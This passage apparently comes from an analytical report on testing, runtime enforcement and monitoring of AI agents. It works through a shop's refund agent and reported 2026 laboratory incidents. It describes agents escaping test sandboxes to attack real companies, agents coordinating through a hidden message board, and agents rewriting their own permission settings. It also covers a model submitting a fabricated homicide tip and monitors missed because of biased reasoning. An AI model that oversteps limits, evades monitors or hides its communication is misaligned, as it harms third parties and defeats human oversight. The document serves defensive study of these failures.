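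*Kairos* (2026) tries to close such gaps by checking everything that enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment. These checks also cover actions that cross the boundary without being declared as tool calls, which a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss.

Permission limits may also not be tamper-resistant. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all let the agent rewrite its own settings file in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and Gemini CLI also did so in a stricter mode that allows file edits. The experiment tested whether the agents could write to the file, but not whether the new settings then took effect. The PocketOS agent didn't need to change any settings, because it found a key with broader permissions in a file.

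Filters that ask a second model to approve actions are harder to judge. Claude Code and Codex CLI both offer one. When the researchers made the second model send empty or broken replies, or none at all, both products safely blocked the action every time, although this took one to three minutes. However, both filters read text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file the agent can write to. The researchers did not try to trick the filters into approving harmful actions, but Wang's results with adaptive attacks suggest that a determined attacker would sometimes succeed.

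When an agent needs a person's approval, the software must tie that approval to one exact action, because a customer who approves a $40 refund has not approved a $400 one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement system in which each confirmation covers one action with its exact details, and the agent can use it only once. No software can ensure that the person reads the request. A person may read a few unusual requests a day but probably won't read hundreds, which is a reason to reserve approval for rare actions with serious consequences.

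Real agents come with different protections. In their ordinary modes, Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, Claude Code asks the user for approval, and Gemini CLI relies on the check in its file tool. In all 45 runs in which an agent started a helper agent, the helper had the same power to write outside the project folder as its parent. *Ring-0 by Default* also compared agents with textbook operating systems. Of 116 mechanisms in the textbooks, 11 had a close equivalent in agents and 65 had none. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections. The researchers tested only 25 of the 116 directly and judged most of the others from documentation and design, so the totals are approximate.

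### One refund per order

The shop's rule is to pay only one refund per order. The obvious check, which counts the refunds that the payment service has confirmed, fails after a timeout. No confirmation has arrived, so the count is still zero and the second payment goes through.

Sankar and colleagues solve this by recording an action before the tool runs. Applied to the refund agent, the gate works as follows.

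1. The agent asks to pay $40 for order 10482. The gate looks for that order in its own record and finds nothing.
2. The gate writes "10482, $40, outcome unknown" in the record, and only then passes the call to the payment service.
3. The service sends the money, but its reply comes too late. The agent receives an error, and the record still shows an unknown outcome.
4. The agent asks to pay $40 for order 10482 again. The gate finds the earlier entry and holds the call.
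5. The gate tells the agent that an earlier payment may have gone through and that it should not try again. A member of staff checks with the payment service, then cancels the second call or releases it.

The record contains information the agent lacks. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a check can only be as good as the information available to it. A gate that saw only the current call would let the second payment through.

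To meet Anderson's requirements, the shop must also ensure that only the gate holds the key to the payment service. If the key is also in a file the agent can read, the agent could pay a customer directly, much as the PocketOS agent reached the volume. The agent must also be unable to edit the gate's record. The third requirement is easy to meet here, because the rule takes a few lines of code and a developer can test it with a handful of cases.

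Even with the gate, the agent can refund the wrong customer once, or cause harm by combining calls that are each allowed.

### How much harm enforcement prevented in experiments

Sankar and colleagues ran customer-service agents with and without their system on 278 simulated tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. They wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools. One rule, for example, lets an agent change an order only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed the change. In their system, a program checks each tool call against the rules and the current records, and refuses the call if any evidence is missing. They also proved mathematically that the program applies the rules as written.

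The tests used five Qwen models, all small enough to run without a large data centre. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in about 2% of task runs, and with it they made none. The zero is partly true by definition, since the same rules decided which calls to block and which to count as forbidden. A separate model judged the results against the full written policy, which covers more than the 45 rules, and found breaches in 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% with it. This smaller fall is probably a better guide to what a shop would gain, although the judge made mistakes too.

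Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 68.9% with a gate that blocked calls without an explanation. When the refusal message included the broken rule and a suggestion for what to do, success was 70.9%, and the difference from having no gate could be due to chance. The explanations also cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, because the agents repeated fewer of them.

Enforcement can also help agents finish their work. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used airline tasks from the same benchmark, where tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, 78% of failures left the records wrong without producing an error message. Four simple checks before each change raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from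 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that result. The benchmark counts a forbidden cancellation as a failure, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to complete the task correctly. The checks added little in retail tasks, because the tools there already refused forbidden requests.

Attacks test runtime checks harder than honest mistakes do. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. On a set of banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time against one undefended model and 44.1% against another, and never with the checks in place. But the benchmark's score missed some harmful actions that the checks let through because the rules allowed them. Attackers could still divert payments to people the customer had paid before, and in a separate set of office tasks with one of the models, nine attacks still deleted something.

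A gate on tool calls also does not block harmful replies. If the refund agent falsely promises a customer $400, the payment gate will not stop it from sending that message. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests of attacks on customer-service and travel agents, attacks that needed only a harmful reply still succeeded in 30.2% of cases with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

### Blocked work and delay

The main objection to enforcement is that a strict gate stops useful work, and there is good evidence for it. In a second benchmark, which mixed attacks with ordinary tasks, Sankar and colleagues let their agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents could not make changes the tasks required. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely needed changes, success on them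 stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

Enforcement that relies on vague judgement also prevents useful work. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used a small language model as a gate to decide which calls to hold. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the gate held 78% of all calls. In a set of office tasks where no attack succeeded even without the gate, it cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

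Exact rules can also be wrong. One of Reddy and colleagues' four checks blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and produced nearly all of the gain in task success. Another was right only 5% of the time. A developer who looked only at the overall improvement would have kept both. Measuring each rule separately would show which ones to repair or remove.

A monitor often lacks the information to determine whether an action is authorised, so if it must decide immediately, it will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. *Kairos* partly avoids this problem by letting the agent continue while holding the action's external effects until a later check approves them. If it refuses an effect, it must notify the agent, which will otherwise continue as if the action had happened. Railway's 48-hour delay works on a similar principle. Holding effects suits deletions and refunds better than urgent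 actions such as emergency alerts.

Checks also take time. A simple database permission check takes microseconds, but one that considers the task and earlier calls may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). At 100 milliseconds per check, a session with 100 calls takes ten seconds longer. The paper suggests a quick check for calls known to be safe and a full one for new or risky calls. An attacker could exploit this sorting by flooding the slow check with borderline requests.

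The refund gate only has to look up an order number, so customers wouldn't notice the delay. The larger expense is the staff time needed to handle the calls it holds. If 1% of payments time out, the gate holds 100 calls a month. If another 2% of requests are valid second refunds, for customers who return two items separately, it holds 200 more. At two minutes each, staff spend ten hours a month on these 300 calls to prevent up to $4,000 in double payments. The looser rule of one refund per returned item would remove two-thirds of that work.

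## Without behavioural monitoring, failures continue unseen

Suppose the shop has tested its refund agent and put the gate in front of the payment tool, but nobody examines what the agent does after that. The gate keeps a record of payments to detect duplicates, but no nightly query checks that record and nobody receives alerts. The agent has stopped paying twice after a timeout, so the shop believes it has solved the problem.

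### Harm made of permitted steps

The shop gives every exchange a new order number. A customer buys a $40 lamp as order 10482 and exchanges it for another at the same price, which the shop sends as order 10655. The customer then returns the second lamp and asks for a refund.

1. The customer's message quotes order 10482. The agent sees a $40 purchase and a returned lamp, and asks to pay $40. The gate finds no earlier refund for 10482 and lets the call through.
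2. A week later the warehouse reports that the parcel for order 10655 has come back. The agent sees another $40 lamp and another return, and asks to pay $40.
3. The gate finds no earlier refund for 10655 and lets this call through as well.

The customer paid $40 once and received $80, yet the agent obeyed the rule of one refund per order. The tests would not have caught this because they check that each order has exactly one payment. The nightly check for double payments would also have missed it because it looks for two payments under one order number.

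A check on single actions misses this kind of harm because neither payment is wrong by itself. The staff also could not have written a rule for every bad combination in advance, because a month's 10,000 requests form about 50 million pairs and nobody can list which are harmful. It is much easier to check that the refunds for one card charge never add up to more than the charge. A query that traces each order back to the original charge would find this customer, along with anyone else who received too much by a route the staff have not thought of. The shop could then add the same check to the gate to stop the next such payment before it goes out.

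Some failures appear weeks after their cause. In an example from Chu, an agent reads a hostile document during a routine web search, and the document alters the agent's long-term memory. Weeks later, the agent behaves differently in an unrelated session. Neither session looks unusual at the time, and an investigator could connect the two only with a record of what entered the memory and when. Testing offers little help, because none of the benchmarks in Chu's survey covers attacks that build up across sessions.

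### The false homicide tip of July 2026

People outside the shop may not report a problem. Customers who receive too much money have no reason to complain, and others may not know that an agent was involved.

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated process in which its Claude Haiku 4.5 model made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then performed them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved homicides. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model submitted the page's tip form, leaving the optional name and contact fields blank. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal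 Tests*.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company acknowledging that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model could therefore send police a fabricated statement without breaking any of the listed prohibitions. Reading the page and inventing an example were harmless, and submitting a form on a practice site would have been harmless too.

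The police site flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips. Officials did not explain why. Anthropic neither built nor controlled the filter that kept this false statement out of a murder investigation.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and only then stopped the automated process. It told the police on 7 October. These dates come from a police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police released it on 9 October, before Anthropic's own report. They found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

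Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts such form submissions in one of four categories. The other three are exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in a tool for fetching webpages. The company writes that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. That fairly describes what happened in Philadelphia, but the outcome there depended on somebody else's spam filter, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the process could have done.

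The models submitted other unwanted forms besides the tip. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them. A daily list of the outside websites where the models had submitted forms could have revealed this pattern without anyone having to judge what any model intended.

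Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Search Engine Journal, the cutoff will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour.

### Records that nobody examines

The Philadelphia tip left a transcript, which Anthropic later used to judge that the model seemed to be writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. But the transcript didn't shorten the 72 days, because nobody had found the submission in it.

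More serious incidents also went unnoticed, in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic identified incidents dating back to April only after it began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026, and it did so within a day. It found another incident, from January, only in August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. People cannot read that many transcripts, so a company of this size needs software to search them.

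The shop is in the same position on a smaller scale. The gate recorded both payments for the lamp, and the shop's order system shows that order 10655 was an exchange for order 10482. A single query could connect these records, but nobody has written one.

### Rules that are wrong or switched off

Monitoring also shows a company when its enforcement has stopped working. When a gate fails to block something, the agent receives no error and the customer gets a refund as usual. An empty list of refused calls may mean that the agent is behaving well or that the gate is off.

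The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had failed to notice that the filters were missing on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that this raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February 2026 risk report, which it published while the filters were still missing. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. In April, it learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip.

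The shop can detect a gate that has stopped working by counting the calls it holds. Under the rule of one refund per order, the gate holds about 300 calls a month, or ten a day. If those calls arrive at random, the chance of a day with none is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000, so a day without a held call is very strong evidence that something has broken. Counting doesn't work for a rule that rarely blocks anything, but the shop can test such a rule by attempting a forbidden payment on a dummy order every morning and raising an alert if the gate lets it through.

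Prevention also helps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intended.

A rule can also be active but wrong. Customers who returned two items complained when the gate held their second refund, so the shop learned that its rule was too strict. Customers with exchanged lamps benefited from a rule that was too loose and did not complain. A shop that corrects its rules only after complaints will therefore tend to loosen them.

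### Tests that grow out of date

The shop's tests reflect how the business worked at release. Since then, the shop may have changed how it numbers exchanges, and the payment service may have changed its error messages. Unless somebody turns live failures into new test cases, the agent can keep passing the old tests while making mistakes they don't cover.

Once a failure is found, the repair depends on its cause. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* distinguishes three causes. The software may break a written requirement under conditions that the tests were supposed to cover, so the developers fix the software and add a test. The requirement may permit something that the people responsible reject, so they rewrite it. Or the real environment may differ from the test environment, so the developers change the test environment. The double refund after a timeout came from an unrealistic test environment,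 because the practice payment tool always replied at once. The refund under a second order number came from a bad requirement, which a more realistic payment tool would not have revealed. The rule "one refund per order" did not express what the shop wanted.

Old repairs can become harmful too. If developers double a time limit to cope with a slow service, they should undo the change once the service is fast again. The paper recommends recording each lesson with its evidence, an owner and the conditions that should trigger a review.

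Tests can also lose value because models change. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The company therefore compares its test results with behaviour in production.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' behaviour in tests and in production. The tasks were long, and in each the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models behaved better in comparable production situations than in the tests, the reverse of the usual worry that models behave well only when they recognise a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results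 in opposite directions.

These tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that scored higher also tended to do better in production. But a developer can't assume that another agent's test scores will also understate its performance in production. The only way to learn whether they are too low or too high is to examine the agent's live behaviour.

### Working out what happened, and to whom

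Suppose the shop's accountant finds at the end of the year that refunds were $6,000 higher than they should have been. The payment records show who received money, but not why the agent paid. To find out why, the shop needs the messages the agent read, the calls it wrote, the gate's decision on each call, and the versions of the model, prompt and rules in use at the time. The PocketOS case showed that asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for these records.

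An outsider usually knows even less. The Philadelphia police had a form with no name on it and no sign that a Claude model had written it. Only Anthropic's records could connect the form to the model. In another case, according to The Insider, the research laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attempt at a simple attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. Without OpenAI's records, an outside observer may be unable to confirm that link.

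On 9 October 2026, US officials said they were requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. To notify the people affected, a company must be able to identify them.

Good records also let outsiders check the company's account. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from before, during and after the security incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR, and the first agreement runs for eight weeks. If Anthropic had kept only its own summary, METR would have had little to investigate.

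### A monitor for each requirement and assumption

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* proposes monitoring each of the agent's important requirements and assumptions, with a response decided in advance, such as halting a release, exposing fewer people to it, switching to a fallback or returning to an earlier version. A team that starts from its logs instead will tend to watch whatever is easy to count, such as errors and response times.

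For the refund agent, the result might look like this.

| Requirement or assumption | What the monitor checks | Fixed response to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| No customer gets back more than they paid | Total refunds for each card charge | Switch off the payment tool and call the manager |
| The payment service replies in time | Share of calls that time out each hour | Send all new refunds to staff |
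| Every payment goes through the gate | Payment service's own list against the gate's record | Cancel the agent's access to the service |
| Refunds are of a familiar size | Any refund larger than all earlier ones | Hold the payment until a person decides |

The last monitor follows an example in the paper, in which an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should ask a person about its first refund of $1,000 or more. If nobody is available to answer, the paper recommends limiting the agent to actions it can reverse, which don't include refunds.

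Deciding on the response in advance saves time during an incident, because the person on duty doesn't have to work out at 3 a.m. whether a timeout rate of 8% justifies stopping refunds. Anthropic did this for its security evaluations, where an alert blocks the tool call, ends the task and notifies a person.

The paper acknowledges that monitors written from the same documents as the software can have the same omissions. If the shop derived its first monitor from the written rule, that monitor would count refunds per order and miss the exchanged lamp. The paper proposes that people review the monitors and add measurements from an independent source. The shop could use the payment service's statement, which lists the money that moved regardless of how the shop numbers its orders. This is a design proposal, and how many failures such monitors would catch in practice is an open question.

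### How often automated monitors are right

A person or a model has to read the transcripts to find problems that simple counts don't reveal. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-stage system. First, small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside a model as it runs. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

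OpenAI tested its monitoring system on a recording of its most serious incident of 2026, in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The monitors had not been active in the evaluations where the incident began. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a live case in September, the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

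The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew what had happened in the Hugging Face incident and had strengthened its monitoring since. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, also notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. When Anthropic tested its new measures on the cases in its October report, they likewise blocked every one. These results show that the monitors can recognise known failures, but not what share of unknown failures they miss or how many false alarms they raise.

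Wang's experiment with reviewers gives a rough idea of both. In his main experiment, the reviewer caught about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked and wrongly stopped about 2% of harmless tasks. A monitor with these rates would produce the following results on the shop's 10,000 monthly requests.

| How often a request is harmful | Harmful requests | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
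|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 78 | 198 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 200 | 0.4% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, but its alerts become less useful when harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, because wrongly flagging even 2% of the harmless requests produces many false alarms. A false-alarm rate is therefore of little use without an estimate of how common the harm is. Wang's attacks were artificial, so a shop would have to measure the rates on its own agent.

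Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nobody looks at what the monitor has cleared. To catch some of them, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag to the next stage. The shop could do the same. If its monitor cleared 9,800 requests and staff read a random 490 of them without finding any harm, the true rate of harm among cleared requests is probably below 3 divided by 490, or 0.6%, which means the monitor could still have missed up to about 60 harmful requests.

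A random sample is good at finding repeated failures but poor at finding single ones. In a 5% sample, a single missed event has a 5% chance of being included. With 20 similar events, the chance of including at least one is 64%, and with 100 it is above 99%. A 5% sample would more likely than not have included at least one of the 20 visa applications, but it would probably have left out the homicide tip.

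If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without stopping the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid rewarding such evasion.

### Cost, privacy and too many alerts

Storage is a small part of the cost. If the full transcript of a refund takes 100 kilobytes, a month of them fills one gigabyte. Analysis costs more, particularly when a large model has to read everything. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI first uses probes, which are checks that need little computing power, and then uses more computing power on the cases that look suspicious. For its most advanced training runs and the internal use of its programming agent, the company skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model, so it doesn't save money there.

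The shop's most useful monitors don't need a model. A query that adds up the refunds for each card charge takes almost no compute, and it gives no false alarms as long as the payment records are right and the shop accounts for deliberate extras such as goodwill payments. The shop can use the model-based reviewer only for problems that can't be counted, such as false promises in emails.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A full transcript may contain a customer's name, address and complaints, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it. The shop can keep two records. The first holds order numbers, charge numbers, amounts, times and results, which is enough for most of the monitors in the table. The second holds the full transcripts, which only a few people may open, and only to investigate an alert or check a random sample.

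Deleting transcripts early protects customers but weakens investigations. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 60 days, the record of the Philadelphia tip would have disappeared before anyone found it. A company that examines its logs every night can delete them sooner than one that searches them only after something has gone wrong. Frequent monitoring can therefore help privacy, even though software reads more of what customers write.

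Too many alerts can undo the benefits of monitoring, because alerts only help if someone acts on them. Reviewing the 200 false alarms in the table would take almost seven hours a month at two minutes each. That is manageable for a shop, but a company with a thousand times as many requests would need more than 40 full-time staff. A second automated check can reduce the load. If it dismissed nine in ten false alarms, the shop's staff would see 20 a month. It would also wrongly dismiss some real cases, so somebody should review a sample of its decisions as well.

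Grouping failures helps too. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* cites a tool that sorts thousands of agent transcripts into 14 types of failure, which a person can review far more easily than a list of separate alerts. At the shop, 40 timeouts in one hour should produce one alert about the payment service rather than 40 about refunds.

The paper also warns against automating so much that people see only the rare and difficult cases, because they then lose the practice they need to handle those cases. The shop's staff could stay in practice by reading a few ordinary refunds from the random sample each week.

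## When a safety test relies on one barrier: laboratory incidents in 2026

AI laboratories deliberately switch off some protective layers when they test a model. Before releasing it, a developer wants to know how much damage it could do in the hands of a skilled attacker. If the model refuses to attack a computer, the developer learns that the safeguards held, but little about whether the model could have carried out the attack. Testers therefore turn off the filters that normally block hacking and give the agent a realistic target.

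Isolation is then almost the only thing preventing harm. An agent instructed to attack a practice server hurts nobody inside a sealed sandbox, but if the sandbox has an opening, the same commands become an attack on somebody's real systems. The model still has its safety training, but before release nobody knows how well that training will hold up under this kind of pressure.

Between 19 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, each discovered that agents had gone beyond the limits of its hacking tests and acted against real people or organisations. Most of the evidence comes from the three bodies' own accounts. Their claims about which protections would have stopped the agents are based on experiments they ran afterwards, and outsiders have not tested those claims.

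### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but the agent did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompt also set no limit on where the agent could look for the flag.

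OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

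Anthropic set out to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July, but it could reach only two. Neither had detected the activity.

The review was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to search for the relevant transcripts missed some. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found another set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

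Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. Anthropic already knew of all four when it widened the search, although the headline in The Next Web credits the large scan with finding the four models. Less severe cases could remain undetected, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police came to light only in late September.

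Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. By the fault-finding formula, a tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that rare. The formula fits only loosely, since four of the six runs were the same exercise, but it may help explain why spot checks did badly. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 5% sample would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of the six.

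Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to act.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by verifying every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs live, and reading transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It thought that telling the models in the prompt that they had internet access might also have changed their behavior. At the end of August, it wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

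The first check seems the most useful for the effort. A script that tries to open an outside webpage from each test machine takes seconds to run. It would probably have exposed the open connection before any agent started work, without anyone having to predict what a model would do with it.

| Layer | Absent | Present but ineffective | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A check that the test machines were offline | Pre-release tests of the models' behaviour | None |
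| Enforcement | Release filters; a stated limit on targets | Isolation from the internet | The package registry's automatic removal of the malicious package, after about an hour |
| Monitoring | Live monitoring of these runs | Automated review of a sample of transcripts | The July and August reviews, months after the events |

### Why the models kept going

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that description, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The agent's "confession" in the PocketOS case is weak evidence for the same reason.

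The new view came partly from re-running the models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence changed. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model mentioned possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself may have been lucky, since it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

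Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since built one, and in that replica Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the same kind of behaviour about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the replica is a simulation, and the newer models attacked only after stating that it was.

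Biased reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss an incident. Anthropic replayed the incidents to several of its monitoring systems. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The filters released with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth, and the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything in the environment as unreal. Checking the network for outside connections avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

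The Next Web attributes the four incidents to a problem in the supply chain for tests, since one partner built all the exercises. That explains why the connection was open, and Anthropic agrees that the incidents would have been prevented if the tests had been isolated as intended. But it doesn't explain why three of the models continued after encountering signs that their targets were real.

### Three weeks from alert to containment at OpenAI

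OpenAI had more protection than Anthropic. Its sandbox was meant to have no direct route to the internet, and its security tools raised alerts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

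| Date in 2026 | Event | State of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around the same time, an internal team sees forbidden access and messages between agents | Isolation fails; the activity continues |
| 27 June | A security tool flags ExploitGym agents scanning the internal network | Monitoring works; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings the internal service down; staff find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and resume the tests | Monitoring works; the repair is partial |
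| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Isolation fails a second time |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Monitoring works; staff begin to stop the tests |

The people who investigated the 27 June alert traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the internal service to leave messages for one another. The on-call staff still let the run continue. An alert about hacking is probably easy to discount during a hacking test, when the agents are told to attack something, but the target this time was OpenAI's own network, not the practice machine.

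One team had seen the messages in May, and the responders saw them in June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or its implications. They therefore treated the outage as a break-in to repair. Staff removed a shared credential and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

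The delay also affected the training of the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It had trained during the weeks when the messages and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and improvising ways to communicate. The monitoring failure in May therefore contributed to the behaviour that isolation had to contain in July.

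Many of the tasks had no solution, which made matters worse. About 22% of them (198 of 898) had never been solved by any model in any of OpenAI's attempts. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

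The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert and found evidence of the link on 20 July. By then, 55 days had passed since agents first reached the internet, and 23 since the June alert. From 27 June onwards, most of the delay was in responding, because people who could have stopped the run had already investigated it.

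| Layer | Absent | Present but ineffective | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Removal of tasks that had no solution | None reported | None reported |
| Enforcement | Release filters and the review of risky tool calls | Sandbox and network limits; the repairs of 5–6 July | The complete block on ExploitGym from 20 July |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these runs | The observation in May; the alert of 27 June | The alert of 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended |

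### OpenAI's claim about its production safeguards

OpenAI writes that the safeguards in its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Those safeguards include filters that screen customers' requests, which very likely would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. But such filters are of little help here. They block hacking tasks, which would have prevented OpenAI from running the test, so it ran the test without them.

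The company also points to the standing instructions and software of Codex, its programming agent. In preliminary experiments, these could cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its level under the lighter instructions used for research models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, about seven would still have taken part, and it took only one agent to start the main board. But the agents drew one another in, so a much smaller group might never have attempted the attack. The experiments don't show which would have happened.

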